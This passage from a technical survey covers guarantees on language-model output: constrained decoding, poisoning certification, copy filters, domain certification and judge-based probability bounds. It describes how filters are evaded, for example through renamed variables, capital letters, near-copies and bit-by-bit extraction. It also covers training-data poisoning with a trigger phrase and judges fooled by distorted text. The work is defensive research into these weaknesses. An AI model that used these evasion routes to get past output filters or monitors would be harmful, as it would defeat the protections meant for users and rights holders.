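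They blame the decoder's incompleteness. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that type-constrained generation gives up completeness on purpose, and this decoder doesn't support some ordinary features, such as calling a function defined further down. When a model starts to use one of these features, the decoder blocks it and forces it to produce text to which it assigns low probability, often until it runs out of time or tokens. In separate experiments with grammars, a complete constraint improved test results by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one, while incomplete constraints cut them by up to 97%. So constraints can make code more useful as well as valid, provided they don't block correct code.

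### Valid output that is wrong or malicious

Most language models generate text from left to right, but diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at once. Blocking bad tokens one position at a time then fails. For example, if two blanks must hold a number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, so either blank can hold a ".", but putting one in both gives "..", which is not a number.

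*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) uses a finite automaton to guarantee valid output. The automaton is a diagram of states joined by arrows labeled with permitted tokens, and a valid text is a path from the start to an accepting state. In each round, the software uses the model's token probabilities to sample a whole path, so the result is always valid. In a speed test, this took about 4% longer than unconstrained generation.

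The table shows some of their results for the model Dream-7B, always taking the likeliest output. With the constraint, every output was valid.

| Task | What the automaton requires | Valid without it | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target number from three others | Correct arithmetic that ends at the target | 53.6% | 53.6% | 100% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | A full grid that keeps the given digits | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
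| Calls to tools, in Python format | A call that fits the tool's description | 36.0% | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| Database queries | SQL grammar, with tables and columns that exist | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% |

In the number game, the constraint covers the whole task, so any valid answer is correct. The Sudoku automaton leaves out the rules about rows, columns and boxes, but the model mostly follows them without being forced to. For database queries, making the invalid 28% valid raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, because most of those queries also had errors unrelated to their form.

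Dang and Ermon warn that people could misuse their method to produce "syntactically valid but malicious" tool calls or database queries. A bank transfer with a correct function name, a properly formed account number and a positive amount satisfies the constraint no matter who owns the account. Constraints may even help an attacker, since a malformed call would have failed.

### Certifying that poisoned data won't produce a phrase

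A decoder can forbid the words "mix bleach with ammonia" in every reply. By contrast, Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use a method called Targeted Partition Aggregation to certify that an attacker who corrupts a limited number of training records can't cause a chosen token or phrase to appear.

The software splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every token. A corrupted record is in only one shard, so it can change at most one vote per token.

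Suppose 20 models vote on the word after "mix bleach with". Ten choose "water", nine choose "cold", one chooses "plain" and none chooses "ammonia". One corrupted record could switch a vote from "water" to "cold" and change the output. To make "ammonia" win, an attacker must take votes from both "water" and "cold". If six votes change to "ammonia", the other two still have at least 13 between them, so one has at least seven and beats it. With seven changed votes, "water" and "cold" can have six each, and "ammonia" wins. The certificate therefore rules out "ammonia" for up to six corrupted records. The general algorithm lowers the leading token's vote count to that of the second, then lowers both to that of the third, and continues until the target wins.

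Ghitu and Wicker call the guarantee that no token changes *stability*, and the guarantee that the output doesn't become one of a predefined set of harmful outputs *validity*. They argue that stability is often the wrong goal for language because different tokens have "substantial semantic overlap". For example, cleaning advice can begin with "You" or "To" without harm, as long as it doesn't go on to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

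The same overlap weakens validity. Harmful advice can also be worded in many ways, and a certificate that rules out the word "ammonia" doesn't cover the brand name of a cleaner that contains it. Someone has to list the harmful outputs in advance, as with the password filter.

The guarantee is easier to use when the possible outputs form a short list. In the largest experiment, 500 small models learned to choose among 150 tools, each training on its own shard of a 50,000-example dataset. Every valid tool call except the one chosen counted as harmful. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is almost the maximum that can be certified with 500 votes. But the models picked the right tool only 67% of the time, and running all 500 in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per response.

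Open-ended replies were harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker trained three sets of 20 models on human judgements of chatbot replies and, for each prompt, used an unsafe reply from the data as the target. With five corrupted records, the certificate ruled out the target's first token for at least 95% of prompts. With nine, it did so for 26% to 55%, depending on the model. Voting also helped against real attacks far larger than the certificate covers. When an attacker corrupted 10% of the data to make a model mention Tesla in response to a trigger phrase, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the group.

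Because a model is unlikely to produce a longer stretch of the unsafe replies exactly by itself, the researchers gave the models the opening tokens and checked whether they could be made to continue with the next one. The same advice in other words would presumably be just as useful to an attacker, but the certificate doesn't cover it.

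## Bounds on copying a text or leaving a permitted subject

The most direct way to stop a model from repeating its training data word for word is a filter like the one for "walnut" that blocks every passage in the data.

### Blocking every run of ten tokens

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter called MemFree. It gives zero probability to any token that would complete an *n*-gram, or run of *n* tokens, found in the training data. They set *n* to 10, so no output contains a run of ten tokens from that data.

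The list is far too long to search directly, so MemFree stores it in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses an item on the list but occasionally reports one that isn't there. Its errors can therefore only block harmless text, and the guarantee stays exact. The full list for an 800-gigabyte training set would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues stored only runs that occurred at least ten times, which took 1.6 gigabytes. The filter cut the number of test passages that a model with 6 billion parameters reproduced exactly from more than 12,000 to four, and those four were too rare to be on the shortened list.

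A 50-token passage can pass this filter if every tenth token is changed and the other 45 stay the same. Models made similar changes without being prompted to. When the filter blocked a token, they would misspell a word, change the spacing or write "&" for "and", and then continue the memorised passage.

Ippolito and colleagues counted such near-copies using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share. They treated anything above 0.75 as a near-copy. By this measure, models without a filter had memorised up to twice as many passages as exact matching showed. They chose the threshold by reading examples and warn that it may count too many passages or too few.

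Changing the style of a prompt could also defeat a filter. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With this option on, it didn't complete a famous function from the video game Quake. It did complete the function when the prompt used French variable names. In a similar test on prose, one version of GPT-3 closely continued 30 of 42 open-source licences from an ordinary prompt, and 13 when the prompt was all in capitals. Those continuations were also in capitals, so a case-sensitive filter would miss them.

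The filter also blocks text that nobody would call copied. In one collection, 88.6% of the reference summaries of American bills contained a run that was on the filter's list. One such run was mostly the name of a law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974.

### Near-copies since 2022

Newer measurements support the main finding and put probabilities on it. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tokens of a text and estimated how likely they were to continue with the next 50, allowing up to five token edits. Adding up the probabilities of every variant is impossible, since with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² variants differ from the original in at most two places. Their method instead follows the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step,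 then adds up the probabilities of the near-copies it finds. The total is a lower bound because the method can miss near-copies.

They tested Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on *The Great Gatsby* and counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least one in a thousand. Exact matching missed 1,606 passages that near-matching found, and for 1,289 of these, the usual sampling settings could never produce the exact text. One of the 1,606 had a near-copy probability of at least 0.863. In another case, the likely output differed from the book by a single space after a dash. The smallest Llama 2 model had only 76 such passages, so exact matching missed more as models grew. *Gatsby* is an unusually famous book, but the gap also appeared on Wikipedia articles, where 2.57% of passages were extractable from a 32-billion-parameter model with edits allowed and 1.42% without.

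*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) finds exact matching too strict for whole books, where outputs run to tens of thousands of tokens, and counts long near-verbatim stretches instead.

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved filter that looks for long quotations in a finished answer and has a model rewrite them. If a quotation over the limit survives several rewrites, the system declines to answer. The filter compares characters instead of tokens and ignores capitals, punctuation and spacing, which closes several of the loopholes above. With a limit of 50 characters, 10.9% of answers based on one set of news articles still contained a longer quotation after rewriting. Declining to answer in those cases brought this to zero, as the guarantee requires.

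A limit of 50 characters on verbatim copying forbids "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has 62, but permits a close paraphrase of an entire article. Zhang and colleagues describe certified protection against non-literal copying as an open problem.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a guarantee in 2023 that doesn't depend on wording. *Near access-freeness*, or NAF, compares a model with a "safe" one that had no access to the protected work. A model *p* is *k*-NAF if, for every protected work *c*, every prompt *x* and every output *y*,

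*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* · safe_*c*(*y* | *x*),

where safe_*c* is a model trained without *c*. Adding this up over any set of outputs gives the same bound for the whole set, including the set of everything that a court would find too similar to *c*. If the safe model would produce something in that set with probability 10⁻¹² and *k* is 10, the actual model does so with probability at most about 10⁻⁹. As with certified unlearning, the promise is relative to a reference, but here it only limits how much more likely an output may become.

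One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, then rescales these values to add up to 1 over all outputs. Suppose the first model has memorised a page and produces it with probability 0.5, while the second produces it with probability 10⁻¹². If the smaller probabilities add up to 0.5, rescaling doubles them, so the page gets probability 2 × 10⁻¹² and *k* for this prompt is 1.

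*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea token by token, pairing a strong model with a small one trained only on openly licensed text. At each step, the method mixes the two models' predictions and limits how far the mixture can move from the small model's prediction. The limits for all steps add up to a total *K*. In one pairing, among settings that removed at least 75% of the measured difference in copying between the two models, the best got 53% of factual claims right, compared with 9% for the small model alone and 37% for a MemFree filter.

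The theorem contributes less to these good results than it might seem. The main version of the method limits the average log-ratio between the two models, not the largest. The strictest setting tested allows 0.1 per token over 200 tokens, a total of 20. If the small model would write a protected passage with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, a total of 20 (using natural logarithms) still allows the mixture to write it about 22% of the time. The evidence that the method prevents copying therefore comes mostly from the tests. As He and colleagues say, the guarantee doesn't certify that an output is non-infringing, and it is only as reliable as the claim that the small model never saw protected text.

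### Two NAF models that copy verbatim

Aloni Cohen (2026) proves with two constructions in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can meet the NAF definition and still output its training data word for word.

The first uses the method that splits the data. Suppose the training program also builds a lookup table from a short summary of each work's ideas to the full text. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a user can innocently type such a summary as a prompt. The model trained on the half containing the work then returns the full text with probability 1. The other model has no entry for that summary, so it writes something ordinary and gives the protected text a tiny probability, say 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The smaller of the two probabilities is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the protected text and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the protected text has probability 1. The theorem about this method still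 holds because *k* can depend on the prompt, but here *k* is about 3,300, which makes the bound too loose to rule anything out.

The second construction works even when *k* is fixed and small. The safe model ignores its prompt and answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it contains no information about any book. The actual model answers the prompt "*j*" with the *j*th bit of its training data. It gives the right bit probability 1 where the safe model gives ½, a ratio of 2, so it is NAF with *k* = 1. A user who asks for every bit in turn can reassemble the whole dataset. With *k* = 0.1, the model can give the right bit only about 53.6% of the time, but a user who asks for each bit 5,000 times and takes the majority answer will almost never get one wrong.

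Nobody trains models like these, and Cohen accepts that NAF may protect well in many natural settings. The constructions show that the definition alone isn't enough, because it limits one answer at a time and people ask many questions. Cohen also discusses some practical evidence from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with a NAF-style defence. Prompting it with a protected picture's original caption gave an infringing image 0.40% of the time. Repeating the prompt and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.64%. However, the defence differed from the published algorithm, so the theorem may not have applied to it.

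NAF also has a legal problem. A defendant could use it to argue that a model without access to the work would have produced much the same thing, but Cohen agrees with critics that this defence would fail because the actual model did have access. In his view, NAF protects people only so far as it makes similar outputs unlikely.

### What the user would have done in a clean room

No guarantee can stop every user from copying, since anyone can paste in a poem and ask the model to repeat it. Cohen therefore tries to protect only users who don't cause the copying themselves. He borrows the idea of a *clean room* from engineering, where a company gives a team the specifications of a rival's product but not the product itself. Any resemblance between the two products then comes from independent work.

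His definition compares two settings in which the same user, with the same outside knowledge, produces a finished work over a whole session with a model. In the real setting, the model has trained on all the data. In the clean room for a work *c*, it has trained on all the data except *c* and anything derived from *c*.

- A user is *β-blameless* if, for every protected work *c*, the chance of producing something too similar to *c* in its clean room is at most β. The same limit covers protected works that the training data never drew on.
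- A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work in the real setting.

A user who pastes in a poem would copy it in the clean room too, so the definition doesn't protect them. A user who types a summary and gets back a whole book is protected, because the model would have written something else if the book hadn't been in the data. The definition covers the whole session, so users can no longer evade it by asking for one bit at a time. Cohen proves that, under mild assumptions, the definition excludes any training method that lets a user extract works from the dataset without knowing anything about it.

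Differential privacy implies this protection if the dataset is *golden*, meaning that at most one item in it derives from any protected work. A golden dataset may contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. This condition deals with the trouble that Brown and colleagues found with secrets spread over many records. If each work affects only one record, removing the work changes only one record, and differential privacy limits the effect. Adding up the risk over the *N* protected works on which the data draw gives

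κ = (*e*^ε · *N* + 1)β + *N*δ.

Because the bound multiplies β by *N*, β must be very small. Cohen's example has ε = 5 and *N* = 200,000. A novelist who accepts a risk of 10⁻⁹ would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a risk of 10% would need about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, apparently leaving out the factor *e*^ε.) Cohen guesses that a careful person could achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or perhaps 10⁻⁹. With δ at the common value of one in 100,000, the bound's other term, *N*δ, is 2, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

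A smaller dataset lowers the bound on risk. With *N* = 20,000, ε = 1, β = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the risk is at most about one in 18,000. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, while one large enough to train a general model from scratch is hopeless. Fine-tuning an existing model on golden data is more realistic, but the theorem would not cover passages that model had already memorised.

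The definition leaves the meaning of "too similar" and "derived from" to the law, so a court or an expert still has to judge them. Blamelessness is even harder to judge, because not even the user can check it. Cohen admits that he has no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, except that they seem to do it every day. He suggests avoiding the question by making the model's provider pay for infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts could determine that by examining the data.

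### VALID: answers that a specialist model also finds likely

The same mathematics can keep a chatbot on its subject. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give the example of a health service's chatbot that an attacker persuades to help with tax fraud. Their method, VALID, uses a large model *L* and a small guide model *G* trained only on text about the permitted subject. It takes a prompt *x* and works as follows:

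1. *L* writes an answer *y* of *N* tokens.
2. The software compares the probability *L*(*y* | *x*) with *G*(*y*), the probability that the guide would write the same text without seeing any prompt.
3. If *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) times *G*(*y*), the software returns the answer.
4. Otherwise *L* tries again, up to *T* times in all, after which the system declines to answer.

For every prompt, the resulting system *M* satisfies

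*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*).

If *L*(*y* | *x*) is above the limit in step 3, the software never returns *y*. Otherwise, each attempt produces *y* with probability at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*), and there are at most *T* attempts, so the software returns *y* with probability at most *T* · 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so no jailbreak can raise it.

For answers of 20 tokens, with *k* = 2 and *T* = 1, 2^(*kN*) is about 10¹². If the guide assigns each token of an answer about tax fraud a probability of one in a thousand, *G*(*y*) is 10⁻⁶⁰ and the bound is about 10⁻⁴⁸. If it assigns each token of a medical answer a probability of one in four, the bound is about 1, which restricts nothing.

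Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. They set *k* so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. On all three subjects, 95% of the off-topic samples then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, *L* had 8 billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. *L* alone scored 73.4% on a set of medical questions. Requiring a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic sample lowered the score to 66.7%, and requiring 10⁻¹⁰ lowered it to 47.7%, because the system rejected more good answers. These certificates cover a finite collection of off-topic answers, since nobody can list them all.

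The guide detects a text's subject much better than its correctness. Emde and colleagues point out that a tax chatbot could properly reply "Once a year" to a question about tax reports, but might give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower. They also expect that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical version might accept dangerous advice that sounds medical.

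Asking for an answer in pieces weakens the bound, much as it does for NAF. In the tax example, if the guide assigns a one-token reply a probability of one in a thousand, the bound for that reply is 0.4%, not 10⁻⁴⁸. The theorem still holds for each reply, but it no longer makes the complete advice practically impossible to obtain.

### From one string to a meaning

Emde and colleagues recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles 10 requests a second and whose owner can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. The system would receive about 315 million requests a year, so even if every one were an attack, the bound would allow about one forbidden answer every three years.

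That figure applies to one exact string. Forbidden advice does the same harm when reworded, so the bound for a meaning is the sum of the bounds for all its phrasings. If a million phrasings carry the same meaning and each has a bound of 10⁻⁹, the sum is 10⁻³. At 315 million requests a year, this allows up to about 315,000 harmful answers. Thirteen words with three interchangeable choices each are enough to give more than a million phrasings. With a billion phrasings, the sum reaches 1, and the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

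The 315,000 is a ceiling and not a forecast. Few requests are attacks, and the large model may rarely or never propose most of the phrasings. The ceiling is also higher than it needs to be if it uses the bound of the likeliest phrasing for all of them. Adding the actual bounds gives a better result. If no phrasing is longer than *N* tokens, then

P(*M* expresses the meaning | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(meaning),

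where *G*(meaning) is the total probability that the guide would write any of the phrasings.

With the earlier settings (*N* = 20, *k* = 2 and *T* = 1), a bound of 10⁻⁹ on the most likely phrasing corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²¹ under the guide. If most of the other phrasings are much rarer, the total probability of all million under the guide might be only 10⁻²⁰. The bound for the meaning is then about 10⁻⁸, which allows three or four harmful answers a year instead of 315,000.

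A useful guarantee about a meaning needs an upper limit on the total probability the guide gives to texts that express it, and that limit is hard to get. Sampling from the guide and counting won't work, because an event with probability 10⁻²⁰ will never turn up in the sample. The search that Cooper and colleagues used for near-copies adds up a similar total, but it reliably gives only a lower limit. One version does give an upper limit, which they describe as often loose. The search also starts from a known passage and counts token edits to decide which texts to include. For forbidden advice, someone would first have to decide which possible texts express it.

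## Probability bounds that rely on a judge of harm

Several methods use a judge, such as a classifier, a list of rules or a person, to decide which answers are harmful. They then bound the probability that the model gives an answer the judge would flag. Nobody has to list harmful phrasings in advance, so the bound can cover paraphrases, riddles and other languages if the judge recognises them.

### What 300 unflagged answers prove

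The simplest method is to send a model the same prompt many times and count the answers that a judge flags as harmful. Even if the judge flags none of 300 answers, the model might still occasionally give a harmful one that the sample missed.

If the model gives a flagged answer with probability *p*, the chance of 300 unflagged answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1.22%, this chance is 2.5%, and for any larger *p* it is smaller still. The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, a statistical method from 1934, rules out those larger values. For zero flagged answers out of *n*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the upper bound as

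1 − (α/2)^(1/*n*),

where 1 − α is the confidence level. With 300 answers and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.22%. The formula has α/2 because the interval keeps half of the allowed error for its lower end. Anyone who needs only an upper bound can use α instead, which gives 0.99%.

The upper bound falls slowly as the sample grows, so showing that the probability is below one in a million would take about 3.7 million unflagged answers. If the judge flags nothing, the lower bound is zero, so we can't tell from the sample whether the model can give a harmful answer.

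### BEAVER: working down from the likeliest answers

Sampling also wastes effort, because a model often repeats answers it has already given. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, avoid this by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. They published the method in December 2025 and have since revised it. It bounds the probability of a *safe* answer to one prompt:

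1. Start with the empty text, which has probability 1.
2. Pick the most probable text that is still unresolved.
3. If the text is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. Replace the text with all its one-token extensions.
4. If the text is a finished answer, ask the judge to accept or reject it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen limit, or the computing budget runs out.

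The lower bound is the total probability of the answers the judge has accepted. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the answers it has rejected. The judge, which the paper calls an oracle, can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, even if that verdict is wrong.

In the paper's small example, a user asks for a command that lists all the files in a folder. The judge rejects any answer that contains `rm` (which deletes files), `chmod` (which changes permissions) or the name of a certain system file. The limit is 0.08.

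| Step | Text picked | Probability | Action | Bounds on a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | extend | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | `ls` | 0.60 | extend | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.36 | extend | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | `ls -la`, finished | 0.30 | accept | 0.30 to 1 |
| 5 | `ls`, finished | 0.18 | accept | 0.48 to 1 |
| 6 | `echo` | 0.15 | extend | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `rm` | 0.12 | extend | 0.48 to 1 |
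| 8 | `echo ~` | 0.10 | extend | 0.48 to 1 |
| 9 | `rm -rf` | 0.10 | extend | 0.48 to 1 |
| 10 | `echo ~`, finished | 0.10 | accept | 0.58 to 1 |
| 11 | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | extend | 0.58 to 1 |
| 12 | `rm -rf /home`, finished | 0.09 | reject | 0.58 to 0.91 |

The remaining texts have a total probability of 0.33, but none is above 0.08, so the search stops. Every answer the model could give is now accepted, rejected or covered by an unresolved text. Counting everything unresolved as harmful gives a lower bound of 0.58 on the probability of a safe answer, and counting it all as safe gives an upper bound of 0.91. The true probability must lie between these bounds, with no confidence level attached.

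The software can save work when no continuation can make a bad beginning acceptable. Here, no continuation removes `rm` or `chmod` from the answer, so the judge could immediately reject any answer that starts with either. That would lower the upper bound to 0.83 with three fewer runs of the model.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of search reaches the limit in fewer runs. Any method that explores the tree one text at a time has to extend every unfinished text above the limit, and BEAVER extends only those texts, of which there are eight in the example.

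The judge in this example is crude. It accepts `echo ~`, which is harmless but doesn't list any files. It would also accept `find . -delete`, which deletes files without using a forbidden word, and BEAVER would add that command's probability to the lower bound on safety.

### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and every prompt included instructions meant to make the model misbehave:

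- In the privacy task, the model completes a list of email addresses from Enron. The judge rejects an answer that contains one of 3,294 real addresses.
- In the secure code task, the model continues a program in C or C++. The judge is a set of rules that look for known kinds of insecure code.
- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence. The judge is a classifier called Detoxify, and it rejects an answer if any part of it, read from the start, scores at least 0.5 for toxicity.

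A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound on the probability of a safe answer is below 90%, safe if the lower bound is at least 90%, and open otherwise. The table adds up the results for the five models, so each task has 1,500 cases. The last two columns compare BEAVER with a sampling method.

| Task | Risky | Safe | Open | Risky cases found, compared with sampling | Runs of the model, compared with sampling |
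|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 768 | 641 | 91 | almost the same | 13 times fewer |
| Secure code | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1.2 times as many | 1.5 times fewer |
| Toxicity | 969 | 218 | 313 | 7.6 times as many | 4.4 times fewer |

The 7.6 figure is less impressive than it looks, because the sampling method in the comparison draws complete answers and adds up the exact probability of each distinct one, instead of using Clopper-Pearson. Like BEAVER, this method gives bounds that are certain, but it needs many samples to do so.

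Ordinary statistics would have found many of the same prompts. On toxicity, the bounds for Gemma-3-12B show that the average probability of a toxic answer is at least 68%. The sampling budget of 2,500 runs allows about 78 answers of the maximum length. If 53 of those were toxic, the Clopper-Pearson method would put the true probability above 50% with 95% confidence, far over the 10% threshold for a risky prompt. For prompts like these, the main benefit of BEAVER is that it gives certainty instead of high confidence.

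The answers were also short, at most 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. The software treats an answer that reaches the maximum as finished, so a reply that turns harmful at token 40 could count as safe. Longer answers are harder because their probability is spread over many more texts. Even for short answers, each tenfold cut in the limit multiplied the number of runs by five to seven.

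Here too, paraphrases make it hard to certify an answer as safe. In a separate test, Wadhwa and colleagues used a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the toxicity task, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse 301 times, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe only once. A model can word a refusal in many ways, and most of the wordings were too improbable for the search to reach.

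### Lower bounds for rare harm

Nazeri and colleagues published a related method in July 2026 that bounds only the probability of harm, and only from below. It can prove that a model's probability of harm on a prompt is at least a certain value, but it cannot prove that the model is safe.

Their search also explores a tree of possible answers, but it favours the branches that look most harmful. The researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, average the model's internal numbers for each group, and take the difference as a direction associated with harm. The search then prefers probable texts for which the model's internal numbers point in that direction. When the judge flags an unfinished text, the software adds its whole probability to the lower bound and moves on. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less, but the total is still a valid lower bound.

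In one experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters received a request for Python packages to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The judge was a list of three program names, and each method could generate 1,000 tokens. In one setting, sampling found no flagged answer, and Clopper-Pearson gave an upper bound of 9.2% on the probability of one. The tree search gave a proven lower bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, or about one answer in 23 million. The range between these bounds is very wide, but the search showed that the model can produce a flagged answer.

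Whether the flagged answers were harmful is debatable. One warned that hacking into someone's Wi-Fi is illegal and unethical, then listed Scapy, a general tool for working with network traffic.

The method also assumes that an answer stays harmful once the judge has flagged its beginning. This is always true for a list of forbidden words. But a judge of meaning might flag "You can mix bleach with ammonia" and then change its verdict if the sentence continued "only if you want to poison yourself". BEAVER doesn't need this assumption if it waits for finished answers, although it uses a similar shortcut for code and toxicity.

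Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity, this version certified 20 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 47. For a small Qwen model, the counts were 6 and 8. But the test checked whether the probability of harm was above 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed the search for harms that are millions of times rarer.

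### Lumos: certificates for random prompts and conversations

BEAVER and the search for rare harm both analyse one prompt at a time. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, built a programming language for describing whole distributions of prompts or conversations. One of their programs certifies a chatbot over conversations with three questions:

1. Start with a network of questions that seek harmful information, with links between questions whose embeddings are similar.
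2. Pick a question at random, then a random question linked to it, then another linked to that one, without repeats.
3. Put the three questions to the chatbot in a single conversation.
4. Have a judge label each answer. The conversation counts as safe only if all three answers pass.
5. Repeat this many times and compute the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of safe conversations.

The interval is valid only if the conversations are independent and come from the same distribution, so the judge must not retain information from earlier conversations or change its standards from one to the next.

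One case study tests models that interpret pictures for self-driving cars. A simulator draws a road scene, and the program asks the model "Is a right turn possible?" The road is always clear, so the judge counts only "yes" as correct. With 200 pictures and 95% confidence, the bounds on Qwen2-VL's probability of answering correctly are 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

Chaudhary and colleagues describe the wrong answers as unsafe, which seems too strong. In their example, the model advises against the turn because visibility is poor. This is overly cautious, and some driving instructors might not call it a mistake. The certificate correctly bounds how often the model fails to say "yes", but it doesn't show how often the car would be in danger.

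Another model, Llava, made more worrying errors. In clear weather, it was right only 19% to 30% of the time about whether the car needed to stop. Shown a barrier directly ahead, it answered that the road was clear.

### Average cases and worst cases

A certificate over random prompts describes the average case. Suppose a distribution contains 10,000 equally likely prompts, 50 of which always produce a harmful answer. The failure rate is 0.5%, which may be acceptable for ordinary users, but an attacker who finds one of the 50 will succeed every time. A random sample of 300 prompts has about a 22% chance of missing all 50.

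BEAVER's bounds cover every answer to a given prompt, however rare, but don't extend to other prompts. The bound from VALID's guide model holds for every prompt, but it applies only to particular texts. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that a model will always fail somewhere in such a large space of inputs, so practical certification has to be statistical. That may well be true for an unmodified model, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

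Wadhwa and colleagues combined the two approaches by running BEAVER on 300 random prompts and computing a Clopper-Pearson bound from the number of risky ones. For each of the five models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of prompts in the privacy distribution are risky.

Chaudhary and colleagues did something similar with an earlier version of BEAVER, and their results show how much the model's settings matter. Across ten sets of prompts, the average bounds put a small Qwen model's probability of keeping an address private between 52% and 76%. When they sampled one answer per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 94% to 99%. BEAVER's bounds cover all possible answers, while sampling tests only what the default settings produce, so a company would need a certificate for the settings it uses.

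### How the judge's errors change the bound

These methods do not prove that the judge is right. Wadhwa and colleagues write that their guarantees are "relative to the specification" that the evaluation states, which is the judge's rule. They add that ordinary safety tests use the same judges, so an unreliable judge undermines those tests as well. This is fair, although people may trust a proved bound more than a test score.

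The effect of the errors is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the true share of harmful answers. Let *t* be the judge's catch rate, the share of harmful answers it flags, and let *f* be its false alarm rate, the share of harmless answers it flags. The share of all answers that it flags is then

*q* = *t* · *r* + *f* · (1 − *r*).

False alarms can only increase the flagged rate *q*, so the true rate of harmful answers *r* is at most *q*/*t*, where *t* is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. If a certificate shows that the judge flags at most 1% of answers, *r* is at most 1.25% for a judge that catches 80% of harmful answers and at most 10% for one that catches 10%. For the 300 unflagged answers, the bound of 1.22% on *q* becomes a bound on *r* of 1.53% with the first judge and 12.2% with the second.

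If a judge wrongly flags 12% of harmless answers, BEAVER could certify a prompt as risky even though the model never gives a harmful answer to it.

Even the cut-off for toxicity can change the result. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues raised the Detoxify score that counts as toxic from 0.4 to 0.8, and the number of risky prompts for one Llama model fell from 243 to 201. Each of these certificates is valid for its own definition of toxicity.

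The catch rate must also hold for the model's answers to the prompt in question. The judge in the file-listing example might catch 95% of harmful commands in some standard collection. But if the only harmful command the model writes is `find . -delete`, and the judge misses it, the catch rate is zero and the certificate gives no bound. A judge that never made mistakes would solve the problem, but it would be the same perfect classifier that an ideal pixel distance requires, according to Tramèr and colleagues' Lemma 4.

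### Judges on adversarial text

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives three reasons why the agreement may not hold for other answers. Attacks can make a model write distorted text unlike anything in the judge's training data. Different models have different styles. And some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than explicit violence.

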